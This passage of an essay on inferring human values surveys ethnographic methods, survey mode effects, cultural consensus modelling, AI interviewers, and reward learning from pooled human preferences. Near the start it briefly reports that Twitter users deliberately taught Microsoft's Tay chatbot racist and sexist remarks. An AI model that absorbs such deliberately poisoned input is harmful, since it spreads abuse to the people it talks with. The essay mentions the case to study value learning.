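But people don't always teach what they value. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to make racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Even a sincere teacher may want different things from a machine than from herself. The woman with the yams might want a machine that distributes food to treat every household alike, but still think it right that she gives to her own cousin first.

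A system trained on people's choices also has to account for who knew about the training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four players in five ignore the notice about training and accept 70 per cent of $3 offers, while the fifth reads it and accepts 50 per cent. The combined rate is 66 per cent, which is wrong for both groups. Developers could separate the groups by recording who read the notice. They could also avoid the problem by telling nobody, but then they would be studying people without their consent, and a growing number of laws require companies to disclose this kind of use.

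### Interviews by AI

People also know they are being studied when an AI interviews them. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with a human or an AI, and told them which. The interviewers asked about times the students had needed help with their studies, including a time when they hadn't asked for it. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the AI was a small model, far weaker than the best available in 2026.

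The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers asked 14, partly because the AI took about 3 seconds to write each question and the humans took 39. Students produced 65 per cent more text in the AI's interviews. Their individual answers to the AI were shorter, though chance could explain that difference. Two coders rated the answers as about equally specific, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate advantage for the human interviewers.

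Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in total. None of those interviewed by a human used it. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the AI interview as just a survey, or that they were tired of its repeated follow-up questions. If manners are the reason, the skipping is partly a good sign, because people who feel free to skip a question may be less likely to make up an answer. Griaule's informants, for example, might have given him fewer names for dung beetles if they had felt free to skip questions.

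People can be too agreeable with a machine as well. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) reports a web survey in which a team from the research organisation NORC randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots. The chatbots asked for more detail and sorted people's answers into categories during the conversation. The answers were more detailed and informative, but people felt slightly worse about the survey. For some categories, the chatbots also included answers that didn't belong, which the team attributed partly to respondents' tendency to agree. This is a problem for Kluckhohn's check, which relies on people objecting when an observer words their values wrongly.

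Nesta, a British innovation agency, has had mixed results with AI interviewers. Guillaud (2026), in *Qui pose la question ?*, summarises an account of its trials by Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times*. In the early trials, people gave short, superficial answers, and some asked ChatGPT what the right answer was. When participants could later reply with voice messages, those who distrusted AI still kept their answers short, but others found it less judgemental than a person and easier to confide in. People who could use their own language instead of English gave much richer answers than in face-to-face interviews. This may be due more to the language than to the AI, and a human observer can gain the same advantage by learning the language, as Malinowski did with Trobriand.

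Anthropic used its Claude model to interview more than 80,000 people in 159 countries about how they use AI, in what it calls the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever done. With so many interviews, chance should have little effect on the results, but a bias that most respondents share would remain, and these people were telling an AI company's product what they thought of AI. In an earlier Anthropic study, 1,250 professionals described roughly two-thirds of their AI use as working with it and the rest as handing tasks over to it. The company's analysis of people's conversations with Claude had found a nearly even split. The difference may be due to the different samples or to work people do after they leave the chat, but the professionals may also have overstated their own role to seem indispensable.

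### Are 14 or 23 per cent of British workers unhappy?

Researchers have run the British Skills and Employment Survey face to face about every five years since the 1980s. In 2024 they also ran a parallel version, mostly online. Guillaud, citing O'Connor's column, reports that 14 per cent of workers said they were dissatisfied with their jobs when interviewed face to face, compared with 23 per cent online. Francis Green, an emeritus professor at University College London who worked on the study, attributes such differences to "social esteem bias", people's tendency to sometimes describe themselves more positively to another person.

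The two versions also reached different people. The National Centre for Social Research's *SES2024 Mode Analysis Report* (2024) says that the parallel survey drew its sample from the centre's existing opinion panel and used telephone interviews as well as the web. The report therefore treats the comparison as a test of both the sampling and the method of asking. If the samples had been alike and the online figure correct, about four in ten dissatisfied workers would have had to hide their dissatisfaction from the interviewer. That seems a lot for a fairly ordinary complaint, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in who took part.

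People are probably franker online. *Mode effects on socially desirable responding in web surveys* (Berzelak and Vehovar, 2024) compared answers to 89 survey items given online, by telephone and face to face. It found that people were less likely to choose answers that made them look good when they responded online, and that such answers were probably a major cause of the differences between the methods. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) had stronger evidence because they could check University of Maryland graduates' answers about matters like failed courses against the university's records. Graduates answered more accurately online than when a person telephoned them. Their accuracy with a recorded voice on the telephone was in between, which suggests that an AI interviewer with a pleasant voice may lose some of the web's advantage.

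Job satisfaction can't be checked against a record. Online answers are probably closer to what people feel privately, but a worker who tells an interviewer that the job is all right may have thought about it harder than one clicking through a form after a bad day. The face-to-face figure is more useful for tracking changes over time. It was 17 per cent in 2012, so dissatisfaction measured that way fell slightly. A team that had switched to the web in 2024 and compared its result with the 2012 figure would have reported a sharp rise. Researchers could test which answers are truer by going back to both groups a year later and seeing which answers better predicted who left their job.

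## Does a people share one set of values?

Nobody would say that the British as a people dislike their jobs, whether 14 or 23 per cent of British workers are unhappy. Ethnographers have been more willing to write that "the Samoans" or "the Zuni" value something, often without saying how many people they asked or how many disagreed. Even an observer with an honest answer from everyone in a village would still have to infer what the village as a whole values, and there may be no values that belong to the village as a whole.

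### Five communities in New Mexico

Anthropologists made their largest attempt to measure the values of whole peoples between 1949 and 1955. They studied the Navajo, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan communities that lived near one another around Ramah, in western New Mexico. Gilkeson (2009), in *Clyde Kluckhohn and the New Anthropology*, reports that Kluckhohn's project had $200,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation and about forty researchers from seven disciplines. All five communities had adapted to the same environment, and all but the Texans, who arrived in the 1930s, had dealt with one another for two generations. Neither the environment nor isolation could therefore easily explain any differences in their values.

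Kluckhohn believed that every culture has integrating principles that its members are largely unaware of, so an anthropologist has to infer them, as a linguist infers a grammar. In his 1958 lecture, he called each way of life a pattern rather than a haphazard collection of customs. He also thought it fairly simple to establish which standards of right and good are most common in a population. His belief in largely unconscious principles is in tension with his own rule that people must be able to agree or disagree with an observer's wording of their values.

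His wife Florence Kluckhohn, a sociologist, and the psychologist Fred Strodtbeck wrote a questionnaire to measure values, which they published in *Variations in Value Orientations* (1961). They assumed that every society faces the same few problems, each with only a few possible answers. The problems were whether human nature is good or evil, how people should relate to nature, whether the past, present or future matters most, whether to prize what a person achieves or what a person is, and how people should relate to one another. They left out human nature because it was hard to test, and wrote 22 short stories about the other four problems for the questionnaire.

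In one story, a man loses most of his livestock. Some of his neighbours say nobody can blame him, because such things happen. Others say he should have used his head and prevented it, and others say he had not lived in harmony with the forces of nature. Respondents ranked the three answers by choosing the best and then the better of the remaining two. In another story, a community must decide where to put a new well. The leading older people could decide, everyone could talk until nearly all agreed, or they could vote.

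The researchers put the questions to small samples in each community, in translation where necessary. The answers that came first overall on three of the problems were:

| Community | People and nature | People and one another | What to prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-American | Nature rules people | The individual | Being |
| Texan | People master nature | The individual | Doing |
| Mormon | People master nature | The individual | Doing |
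| Zuni | Harmony | The group of equals | Doing |
| Navajo | Harmony | The group of equals | Doing |

The researchers had written down predictions for every community except the Zuni. They were right about most of the first choices, though they had wrongly expected the Mormons to put harmony with nature ahead of mastery. The method therefore detected something that people who knew these communities recognised. But it gave the Zuni and the Navajo the same first choice in every column, which leaves out differences that anyone who has lived with both would want to describe. In Florence Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck's theory, every society contains all the answers, and societies differ in how they rank them. They did not claim that everyone in a community agreed.

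Asking different peoples the same question also proved difficult. In the 1960s a researcher adapted the stories for Punjabi Sikh farming families in California and had to replace the dying livestock with failing orchards. He also dropped the original questions about what others in the community would choose, because students who tried them out thought they sounded like gossip.

The Ramah project produced more than sixty books and articles, but Gilkeson notes that it did not produce the unified theory or common methods Kluckhohn had wanted. The French anthropologist Louis Dumont blamed this on the lack of any account of how a culture's values fit together. Roy D'Andrade thought the researchers had no way to decide how many values to compare. Kluckhohn died in 1960, and by the time the main summary volume came out in 1966, interest in values had passed its peak. According to Shweder and Beldo's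 *Culture* (2015), anthropologists also spent the fifty years after 1952 debating, distrusting and scorning the broader concept of culture, which Kluckhohn had helped to define.

### Two Crows denies this

One source of that distrust was older than the project. In 1884 the missionary and ethnographer James Owen Dorsey published a study of the Omaha in which he would state something about them and then add that Two Crows, one of his Omaha informants, denied it. The linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir recalled in 1938 that this had shocked him as a student. He thought Dorsey should have settled the matter before publishing, but later decided that Dorsey had been ahead of his time. Two Crows's reasons for disagreeing were as much a part of Omaha life as the statement he denied.

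Kluckhohn had studied with Sapir and accepted some of this. In his Navajo fieldwork he recorded how often people did things and how many took part in each ceremony, which Ruth Benedict dismissed as "counting noses". Counting at least let him record dissenters like Two Crows, whereas Benedict's sentence about what a good Zuni man never does left out any Zuni who did it.

Lila Abu-Lughod went much further in her 1991 essay "Writing Against Culture". She argued that when anthropologists write about "a culture", they make other people seem more alike, more consistent and less changeable than the anthropologists know themselves to be, and so more foreign. She proposed writing about particular people instead. For example, an ethnographer could describe how one Bedouin man in Egypt and his three wives, whom Abu-Lughod had known for years, lived together and quarrelled, without generalizing that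 the Bedouin practise polygyny.

This is a strong objection to the 150 or so statements about "Samoans" that a critic counted in Mead's book. It is less useful to anyone who has to act for many people at once, like a government planning a famine store or a company training a chatbot, because they have to generalise. But a generalisation can include the dissenters. For example, "Nine of the twelve women I asked thought the gift was a duty" is a general statement about a village, but it makes clear that the women didn't all think alike.

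The sociologist Ann Swidler raised a different problem in "Culture in Action" (1986). She thought that culture influences what people do mainly by supplying a "tool kit" of habits, skills and stories, and only secondarily by shaping what they want. Her example was poor Americans. Surveys found that they wanted much the same things as the middle class, such as secure work and a stable marriage, though some writers had accused them of holding different values. Many lacked the confidence, contacts and know-how to get these things, and people tend to stay with the ways of life they know how to manage.

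In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Swidler's argument is that groups often share a reward function but differ in their planners and in the actions open to them. A program that assumes the same planner for everyone would attribute the two groups' different behavior to different values. Swidler's argument has limits. The moral outlooks that teenagers in Stephen Vaisey's study chose from a list helped predict their conduct years later, and Swidler also allowed that people may follow an explicit ideology quite directly in unsettled times. Her warning matters most for comparisons between rich and poor or between majority and minority, where skills and opportunities are likely to differ.

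### How much do countries differ?

Large surveys let researchers compare the differences in values between peoples with the differences within them. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) uses three datasets, each with its own measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from representative samples in 62 countries.

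Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that culture does not determine values in any strong sense. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important. Only values to do with conformity looked like good candidates for values that members of a culture share. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out the possibility that countries seemed alike only because people judge themselves against their neighbours or use rating scales differently.

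Other estimates support the same conclusion. In 2016 Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman pooled 558 studies of work-related values and estimated that about 80 per cent of the variation was within countries. In a later study of answers from 144,857 workers, language group explained 7 to 17 per cent of the variation, depending on the value. For personality traits, which few people would call products of culture, the range was 3 to 12 per cent.

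On those figures, the gap between two typical language groups is about as large as the gap between the Latino and White players in the cooking game. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group would hold the value more strongly about 59 to 64 times in 100.

Some of the variation inside countries is noise, because people misread questions or answer carelessly. If 30 per cent of all variation were noise, group membership that seemed to explain 12 per cent of the total would explain about 17 per cent of the rest. The surveys also use abstract words, so matching answers can hide disagreement. Two people may both rate loyalty to friends as very important but disagree about whether a friend with an empty store is owed a basket of yams.

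Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that each people has its own set of values, which its members mostly share. They also suggest why peoples can seem so different to a visitor. People can follow a norm they don't believe in, so two villages whose members want much the same things could have opposite rules about gifts. An observer who watched only the gifts would think the villages' values differed more than they do.

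### Testing for a shared culture

An ethnographer with only a dozen informants needs to know whether they share a culture and whom to believe when they disagree. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder cite the disputes over Samoa and Tepoztlán as reasons to want an objective way to decide. Their cultural consensus model works like marking an exam without the answer key. Students who know the subject agree because their answers are right, while students who guess agree only by luck. A marker can therefore work out who knows the subject from the pattern of agreement alone, then reconstruct the key from the best students' answers.

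The model has three assumptions:

1. Each question has one correct answer, meaning the answer that the culture gives, and it is the same for every informant.
2. Informants answer independently of one another.
3. The questions are equally hard, so an informant has the same chance of knowing each answer. This chance, *D*, is the informant's competence.

An informant who doesn't know an answer picks one of the *L* options at random. If the informant knows a proportion *D* of the answers, the chance of a correct answer is *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*. With five options, someone who knows 70 per cent of the answers gets 76 per cent right on average.

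Now take two informants, *i* and *j*. The chance that both know an answer is *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ, and in that case they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match by luck one time in *L*. The chance of a match, *M*, is therefore

*M* = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*,

which rearranges to

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

The ethnographer can count how often two informants' answers match and use that to calculate the product of their competences. Three informants form three pairs, which give enough products to solve for each informant's competence.

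Suppose, with invented numbers, that three women answer 50 yes-or-no questions about who should receive food at harvest. Ana and Bea give the same answer 43 times, Ana and Cat 34 times, and Bea and Cat 33 times. With *L* at 2, the three products are 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. The ethnographer can use these to calculate each woman's competence without being told any of the correct answers. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.81, so hers is 0.9. Bea's is then 0.72 ÷ 0.9, or 0.8, and Cat's is 0.36 ÷ 0.9, or 0.4.

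The model then estimates the answers from each person's chance of being right on any question, which is 95 per cent for Ana, 90 for Bea and 70 for Cat. If Ana and Bea say yes and Cat says no, the probability that the culture's answer is yes is about 99 per cent. If Ana says yes and the other two say no, a simple vote would give no by two to one, but the model gives yes a probability of 47.5 per cent.

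With three informants, the equations can usually be solved whether or not the women share a culture. With a fourth, there are six pairs but only four competences to find, so the equations may have no solution. In practice, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for a whole table of agreements. If there is one culture, competence should explain several times as much of the agreement as the next quantity, and nobody's competence score should be negative.

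Romney and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They gave 41 students in California 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences calculated from the students' agreement with each other alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from their actual marks, and the model recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. With only four of the students, including two who had scored poorly, it still recovered 37.

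They then applied it to beliefs about illness in a Guatemalan town. Twenty-four people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The first factor explained 69 per cent of the variation and the second 8 per cent, and the average competence was 0.82, so these people shared a set of beliefs about contagion. People had also sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a distinction that many writers had described as a shared belief across Latin America. Here the first two factors explained 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the first factor. Romney and colleagues checked whether the other 12 shared a hot-cold system of their own, but those 12 didn't agree with one another either.

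That second result may be the more valuable, because an ethnographer who had talked to two or three articulate people about hot and cold medicines could easily have written a chapter on them, as Griaule did on Dogon dung beetles. The test also needs few people. Under the model, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions with 99 per cent confidence.

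### What agreement leaves out

The model's one wrong answer in California was to a question about whether an actor named Burton had played Spartacus in the film. Kirk Douglas played him, but most of the students said Burton. When informants share a mistake, the model scores it as correct, with high confidence. This is harmless for many questions, because an ethnographer studying beliefs about contagion wants to know what people believe, whether or not a doctor would agree. It is a problem when informants are reporting on something other than their own beliefs, including one another.

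In a 2020 paper, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported a case of this in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many other men agreed. If an ethnographer had asked these men what people around them believed, their answers would have erred in the same direction, and asking more men would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Informants can also agree because they share a source, such as a sermon or a tour guide, which violates the assumption that they answer independently.

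The more basic limit is that competence measures what people know. Suppose a researcher in Samoa in 1926 had asked whether an unmarried girl ought to be a virgin, and whether her brother ought to beat her if he caught her with a lover. Chiefs, pastors and girls with secret lovers would probably have given much the same answers. Using the model, the researcher would have correctly found one culture and high competence all round, since they all knew the rule, but could not have learned which of them believed in it. Romney and colleagues say that they built the model for shared beliefs, and that researchers would need other models for preferences. But they also cite work in which how close people were to the shared view of disciplining children helped predict whether their families used corporal punishment, so knowing a norm and living by it can go together.

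This model has no way to represent an informant who understands the accepted answer and rejects it, so Two Crows's denials would lower his estimated competence, and his answers would then count for less. Romney and colleagues think it is probably a good feature that the model breaks down when people hold firmly to "incorrect" answers, because a culture in which everyone had a private view of everything would not be a culture. That seems right for the names of plants, but for values it would mean treating a reformer's disagreement as ignorance of what others accept.

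A researcher can reduce the problem by asking each question twice, once about what people here think and once about what the informant thinks. Florence Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck already had the questions needed for this in 1961, but the Californian researcher later dropped them. In 2012 Royce Anders and Batchelder also extended the model to sort informants into several groups, each with its own answer key, though a lone dissenter like Two Crows would still not count as a group.

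### Learning from people who disagree

Developers usually train a chatbot on human judgements by pooling comparisons from many raters and fitting one reward function to all of them. The formula is much the same as the one for the woman with the yams, where σ measures how erratically a single person chooses. When the comparisons come from many people, the method treats their disagreement as one person's inconsistency. If half a village firmly wants the surplus yams sold and the other half firmly wants them given away, the pooled choices split evenly, and the fitted reward function gives both options the same value, as if the villagers didn't mind. A helper using it would treat either decision as harmless, when either would anger half the village.

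Pooling also settles disputes by a rule that nobody chose. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that it amounts to a voting system called the Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time somebody prefers it to another option. Suppose that 55 villagers would rather sell their surplus yams than give them away, and would rather give them away than store them. The other 45 prefer giving to storing and storing to selling. Giving scores 145 points, selling 110 and storing 45, so the system learns to give the yams away, although most people would rather sell them. If the developer had never asked about storing, selling would have won by 55 to 45. Either outcome is defensible, but which one the system learns depends on whether the developer asked about storing, which nobody ranked first.

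The alternative is to learn each person's values separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of the values that matter in some setting. Its algorithms use behaviour and comparisons to learn how far each action serves each value and how much weight each agent gives each value. An agent's reward for an action is the weighted sum of how far the action serves each value.

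In the yam example, the list of values might include looking after kin and feeding the neediest. One woman gives these weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If each has to choose between a well-fed cousin and a hungry stranger, the first woman gives her basket to the cousin and the second gives hers to the stranger. A system that used their average weights, 0.55 and 0.45, would send both baskets to the cousin, which is not what the second woman would choose.

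Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on two simulations, one of firefighters and the other of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The second was difficult because the values were correlated. Values are also correlated in a village where the neediest household is usually a cousin's, so an observer can't tell from a gift to that household whether the giver cares more about need or kinship. With real people, the list of values may again leave out fear of gossip. A weighted sum also implies that everyone would give up any value for enough of another, but some people say there are things they wouldn't do whatever they got in return.

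Learning each person's values separately takes a lot of data per person. One compromise is to infer groups from people's choices and learn the values of each group, as Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues did for language models in 2024. Sorting people by nationality or ethnicity is easier but much less informative. If language group explains 7 to 17 per cent of the variation in a value, knowing someone's group reduces the typical error in guessing how strongly they hold it by only about 4 to 9 per cent. A system would do better to start from what nearly everyone values, treat a person's country as weak evidence, and revise its guess as it learns about the person.

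Often a system doesn't need to combine people's values, because it can help one woman give to her cousin and another to a stranger. But a village can only put its well in one place. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a scheme by Enrico Liscio and colleagues that first identifies the relevant values, then estimates each person's priorities, and only then combines them. Separating these steps at least lets people see and argue about the rule for combining priorities. Chakraborty and colleagues chose to make the worst-served group as well off as possible, which protects minorities but can let a small group outweigh a large one. The communities around Ramah would not have agreed on a rule either. On questions about how people should relate to one another, the Texans and Mormons leaned towards answers in which everyone keeps their own opinion and the majority wins, while the Zuni and Navajo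 leaned towards answers in which people keep talking until nearly all of them agree.

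## How do ethnographers guard against error in the field, and can an AI system do the same?

Ethnographers have known about most of these problems for decades and have developed several ways to catch mistakes while still in the field. Each safeguard deals with a different kind of error, so an ethnographer who is excellent at one can still go wrong by lacking another, as Malinowski did in the Trobriands.

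### A year in the village

People hide things from strangers, so ethnographers try to stay until they are no longer strangers. Bernard's textbook chapter *Participant Observation* describes David Price, who lived among farmers in Egypt's Fayoum oasis. Each farmer had a fixed time every week to irrigate his fields. After eight months, the farmers began to tell Price privately that they sometimes took one another's water. If he had left after six months, he might well have reported that everyone kept to the schedule.

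In 1962 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll tested whether long stays generally make a difference. He borrowed the idea from factories, where inspectors check samples of the output for signs that something is wrong with the process. According to Janda's *Data Quality Control and Library Research on Political Parties* (1970), Naroll took ethnographies of 37 societies and noted six facts about how each ethnographer had worked, including the length of the stay, knowledge of the language, and whether the ethnographer was a social scientist, a missionary or an official. He then checked whether these facts were related to what the ethnographers reported about signs of social stress, such as witchcraft accusations.

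Heider noted that observers who stayed longer reported witchcraft more often. But Naroll found no evidence that professional social scientists were more trustworthy than missionaries. Many missionaries live in one place for decades and preach in the local language, so time in the field may matter more than training.

The longer stays may not have caused the difference. Carol Ember and two colleagues, in a chapter of Bernard and Gravlee's *Handbook of Methods in Cultural Anthropology* (2015), note that short visits may be more common in complex societies, where fewer people may believe in witches. They add that researchers have since run many checks like Naroll's and have hardly ever found that a pattern across societies came from the way ethnographers had worked. This is reassuring for anyone comparing hundreds of societies, because scattered mistakes tend to blur real patterns and seldom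 create false ones, but it doesn't help someone relying on a single account of one people.

Knowing the local language guards against mistranslation and lets an ethnographer overhear things that nobody would say to an interpreter, but many ethnographers work without it. Sepielak, Wladyka and Yaworsky surveyed field researchers in American sociology and anthropology programmes for *What happens when researcher and researched speak different languages*, and found limited skill in field languages and widespread use of interpreters.

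Even an accurate interpreter can distort what an ethnographer sees. Gerald Berreman worked in Sirkanda, a village in north India, with a Brahmin interpreter who neither ate meat nor drank alcohol. The villagers didn't eat meat or drink in front of either man. Three months in, the interpreter fell ill and Berreman hired a Muslim schoolteacher who did both. Berreman then discovered that people of different castes often held parties together with meat and liquor. The villagers still took six months to become comfortable sacrificing animals around him.

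An AI system could do without the interpreter. The best language models converse in dozens of languages, although they are weaker in those with little written text, including many that ethnographers have had to learn. But the people of Sirkanda reacted to who the interpreter was, and would probably also react to whoever brought the system.

Price's farmers talked after eight months because they had come to know him and had presumably decided that he wouldn't report them. A machine could also easily stay longer than any ethnographer, but a microphone left on a shelf for eight months would give the farmers no reason to think they wouldn't be reported.

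### Arriving unannounced

An observer whom everyone trusts still can't be everywhere, and tends to watch whatever is nearby, striking or convenient. A guide on the United Nations University's website describes how this affected early studies of work. For four weeks in 1964, Richard Lee recorded how many days people at a !Kung San camp in the Kalahari spent getting food. In the second week their work fell from 37 person-days to 22, because Lee had given them food. He left that week out, which raised his estimate of the average working week from 2.2 days to 2.5. In the fourth week they worked 77 person-days, so another month might have given a very different average.

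To measure how the Machiguenga of Peru spent their time, Allen Johnson picked times at random, arrived unannounced and noted what everyone was doing at that moment. He published the study in 1975, and Gross (1984) reviews the method in *Time Allocation*. In 130 of his 815 observations of married women, or about 16 per cent, the woman was making something, usually cotton cloth. Johnson visited only between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m., so this comes to just over two hours of a 13-hour day. He could estimate this without seeing a weaving session begin or end. If the observations were independent of one another, the margin of error from chance is about 20 minutes either way.

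The method is also efficient. Gross imagines a village of 1,500 people. An observer who makes seven random household visits a week would collect 2,730 records in a year, in about 121 hours of work. One who spent the same time sitting in ten chosen households would collect about 1,200 records, all from the same 75 people.

Random visits have been especially useful for recording the work of women and children, which earlier ethnographers often failed to count even when it happened in front of them. Lu, Fariss and Bilsborrow used almost 24,000 observations from such visits in the Ecuadorian Amazon to test the idea that women occupy a private sphere and men a public one. Because the records have the same form everywhere, researchers can pool them, as *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* does for eight populations.

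But the observer misses what people do at night or in private, and will probably miss a festival that comes once every few years. Heider's view of the Dani changed when he finally saw such a festival. The observer also can't tell from the visits what an act means. Gross gives the example of a man waving a long stick, who might be fencing, practising karate or conducting an orchestra. We can't tell from Johnson's figures whether the women liked weaving or just needed cloth.

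An AI system could sample behaviour this way more easily than an ethnographer could. Gross describes a management study in which office telephones rang at random times and employees wrote down what they were doing. A smartphone app could do the same for millions of people. However, people are less likely to answer while driving or arguing, so the missing moments would differ from the recorded ones. Sensors in the home would miss less, but many people would refuse to have them.

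### Women's wealth in the Trobriands

Random visits can also keep an ethnographer from relying on one faction. Madeline Ritter, who spent a year in a Kanela village in Brazil, visited 24 households a week at random hours. After several months, a villager drew the village circle in the dust and pointed to the few houses that other anthropologists visited. He said people liked her because she went to every house.

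Most ethnographers instead choose their informants deliberately, trying to include both sexes and different ranks and factions. This protects them against mistaking one group's view for everyone's, as McGoodwin might have done in Mexico if he had relied on men.

Malinowski spent a long time in the field and knew the language. But when the American anthropologist Annette Weiner began fieldwork in a nearby village in the early 1970s, she found a system of exchange that he had paid little attention to. She described it in *Women of Value, Men of Renown* (1976). She had not originally planned to focus on women, but on her first day in the village some of them took her to watch a ceremony for someone who had died, where women gave away bundles of dried banana leaves and skirts made of banana fibre. At a large ceremony they might give away thousands of bundles.

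This changed the meaning of the yam gifts that Malinowski had described at length. Every year, Trobriand men grew yams for their married sisters' households, which he explained mainly as a brother's duty. Weiner found that a husband who received yams from his wife's brother had to help his wife obtain bundles when one of her relatives died, and could spend a good deal of his own wealth on them. A program trained on Malinowski's records would have had a great deal of information about the yams and almost none about the bundles, so it could easily have mistaken one half of an exchange for generosity.

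The women's exchanges may have grown in the half century between the two studies, but Malinowski had mentioned women's gifts at funerals in passing, so he could have followed them up. Weiner's discovery also shows a weakness in choosing informants deliberately. An ethnographer can balance the sample only across divisions that they already think important. Malinowski talked to some Trobriand women, but he didn't expect their banana leaves to matter.

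### Seven hundred thousand conversations

AI companies already have far more informants than any ethnographer. In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying what people use Claude for without having analysts read their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. A program groups similar summaries.
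3. A language model names and describes each group, and the system drops groups that are too small to protect people's privacy.
4. Analysts study the groups that remain.

The team tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it identified the topics with 94 per cent accuracy. They then used it on a million real conversations, where it found differences between languages that a team of ethnographers would have needed years to look for.

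Saffron Huang and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used the same approach in *Values in the Wild* (2025). They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and set aside those that were mostly factual, which left 308,210. A language model then listed the values that appeared in each, producing 3,307 different values for Claude's replies and 2,483 for what the users wrote. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common in the replies, each appearing in about 23 per cent of the conversations.

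The study mainly examined the values Claude expresses, so it is at best a first attempt at studying users' values. Human checkers agreed with nearly all the model's labels that they reviewed, which shows that the labels were reasonable readings of the text. But people and models may share assumptions, as they seem to when they interpret choices between sweets.

One advantage of chatbot conversations as evidence about people is that no researcher prompted them. Someone who asks for help with an apology to her sister may reveal a good deal about what she thinks sisters owe each other, and unlike Griaule's informants, she has no anthropologist to please. But people mostly bring a chatbot the problems they think it can help with, so they have no reason to ask about a duty they have never doubted, such as feeding a neighbour.

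The sample is also very uneven. In September 2025 Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population, among the countries where it offers the service. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. A working-age Singaporean therefore had about 23 times as much weight in the data as a working-age Nigerian. Analysts could give each Nigerian conversation more weight to correct for this, but that would treat Nigerians who use Claude as representative of those who don't, and the users are probably richer and better educated. The data also leave out children, people without internet access and those who prefer another company's chatbot.

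Frequent users pose a further problem, because the 700,000 conversations come from fewer than 700,000 people. Janda's project had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. He applied Naroll's method to writings about political parties, including 34 documents on Guinea. The most common entry under field research was more than a year in the country, which made the collection look well grounded, but Victor DuBois wrote most of those documents.

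Privacy protections also limit what analysts can learn. An ethnographer who hears something puzzling can go back the next day and ask about it, but Clio's analysts aren't supposed to know whom to ask. Dropping small groups also removes unusual opinions, so if Two Crows had used Claude to explain why he disagreed with the other Omaha, his reasons would probably have been lost at the third step.

### Evidence from different sources

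Every method has its own faults, so ethnographers compare the results of several. Audrey Richards, who studied the Bemba of what is now Zambia in the 1930s, checked her observations of their work against interviews and diaries. She had to watch as well as ask, because people couldn't tell her how long their tasks took.

Combining watching with asking guards against error more when the two methods fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ethnographer has a yes-or-no question about a village, and that each method gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the methods agree 68 per cent of the time, and when they agree, the answer is right 94 per cent of the time. If they always go wrong together, the answer they agree on is still right only 80 per cent of the time. The cultural consensus model relies on the same kind of independence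 between informants.

The best evidence for this safeguard comes from cases in which one source corrected another. Court records, which were independent of Mead's informants, showed that she was wrong about rape in Samoa. But sources can disagree without either being wrong. In *Concordance between ethnographer and folk perspectives*, Weisner's team asked children who was looking after them, and treated agreement between the children and observers as separate from accurate recall. Kline, in *Mixed methods in the study of informal teaching in Yasawa, Fiji*, adds that researchers who use the same method in two very different cultures may be asking different questions.

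An AI system could compare purchases, messages, movements and survey answers for the same person, which is more than most ethnographers see. But these records often share a source of error. In a household where the husband owns the only phone, his wife's messages, searches and purchases may all appear as his. The records would agree with one another but misrepresent both spouses. Similarly, if a single language model interprets every record, any wrong assumption it makes about people will turn up in all the results.

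### Taking part

The remaining safeguard is taking part in daily life, which can expose mistakes that the observer doesn't know enough to ask about. A participant will break rules without realising they exist, and other people will react. According to Bernard's chapter, one sign of success is that people laugh at what the observer does only when it was meant to be funny.

In the 1960s, Jean Briggs lived in the Canadian Arctic as the adopted daughter of an Inuit family. *Never in Anger* (1970) describes how visiting sport fishermen borrowed one of the community's two canoes, damaged it, and asked for the other. Briggs lost her temper with them on her hosts' behalf. Her hosts were appalled, and they largely avoided her for about three months. She had already noticed that they seldom showed anger, but an observer could have put that down to calm temperaments or an uneventful life. Their reaction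 to her outburst was much better evidence that they thought people ought to control their anger.

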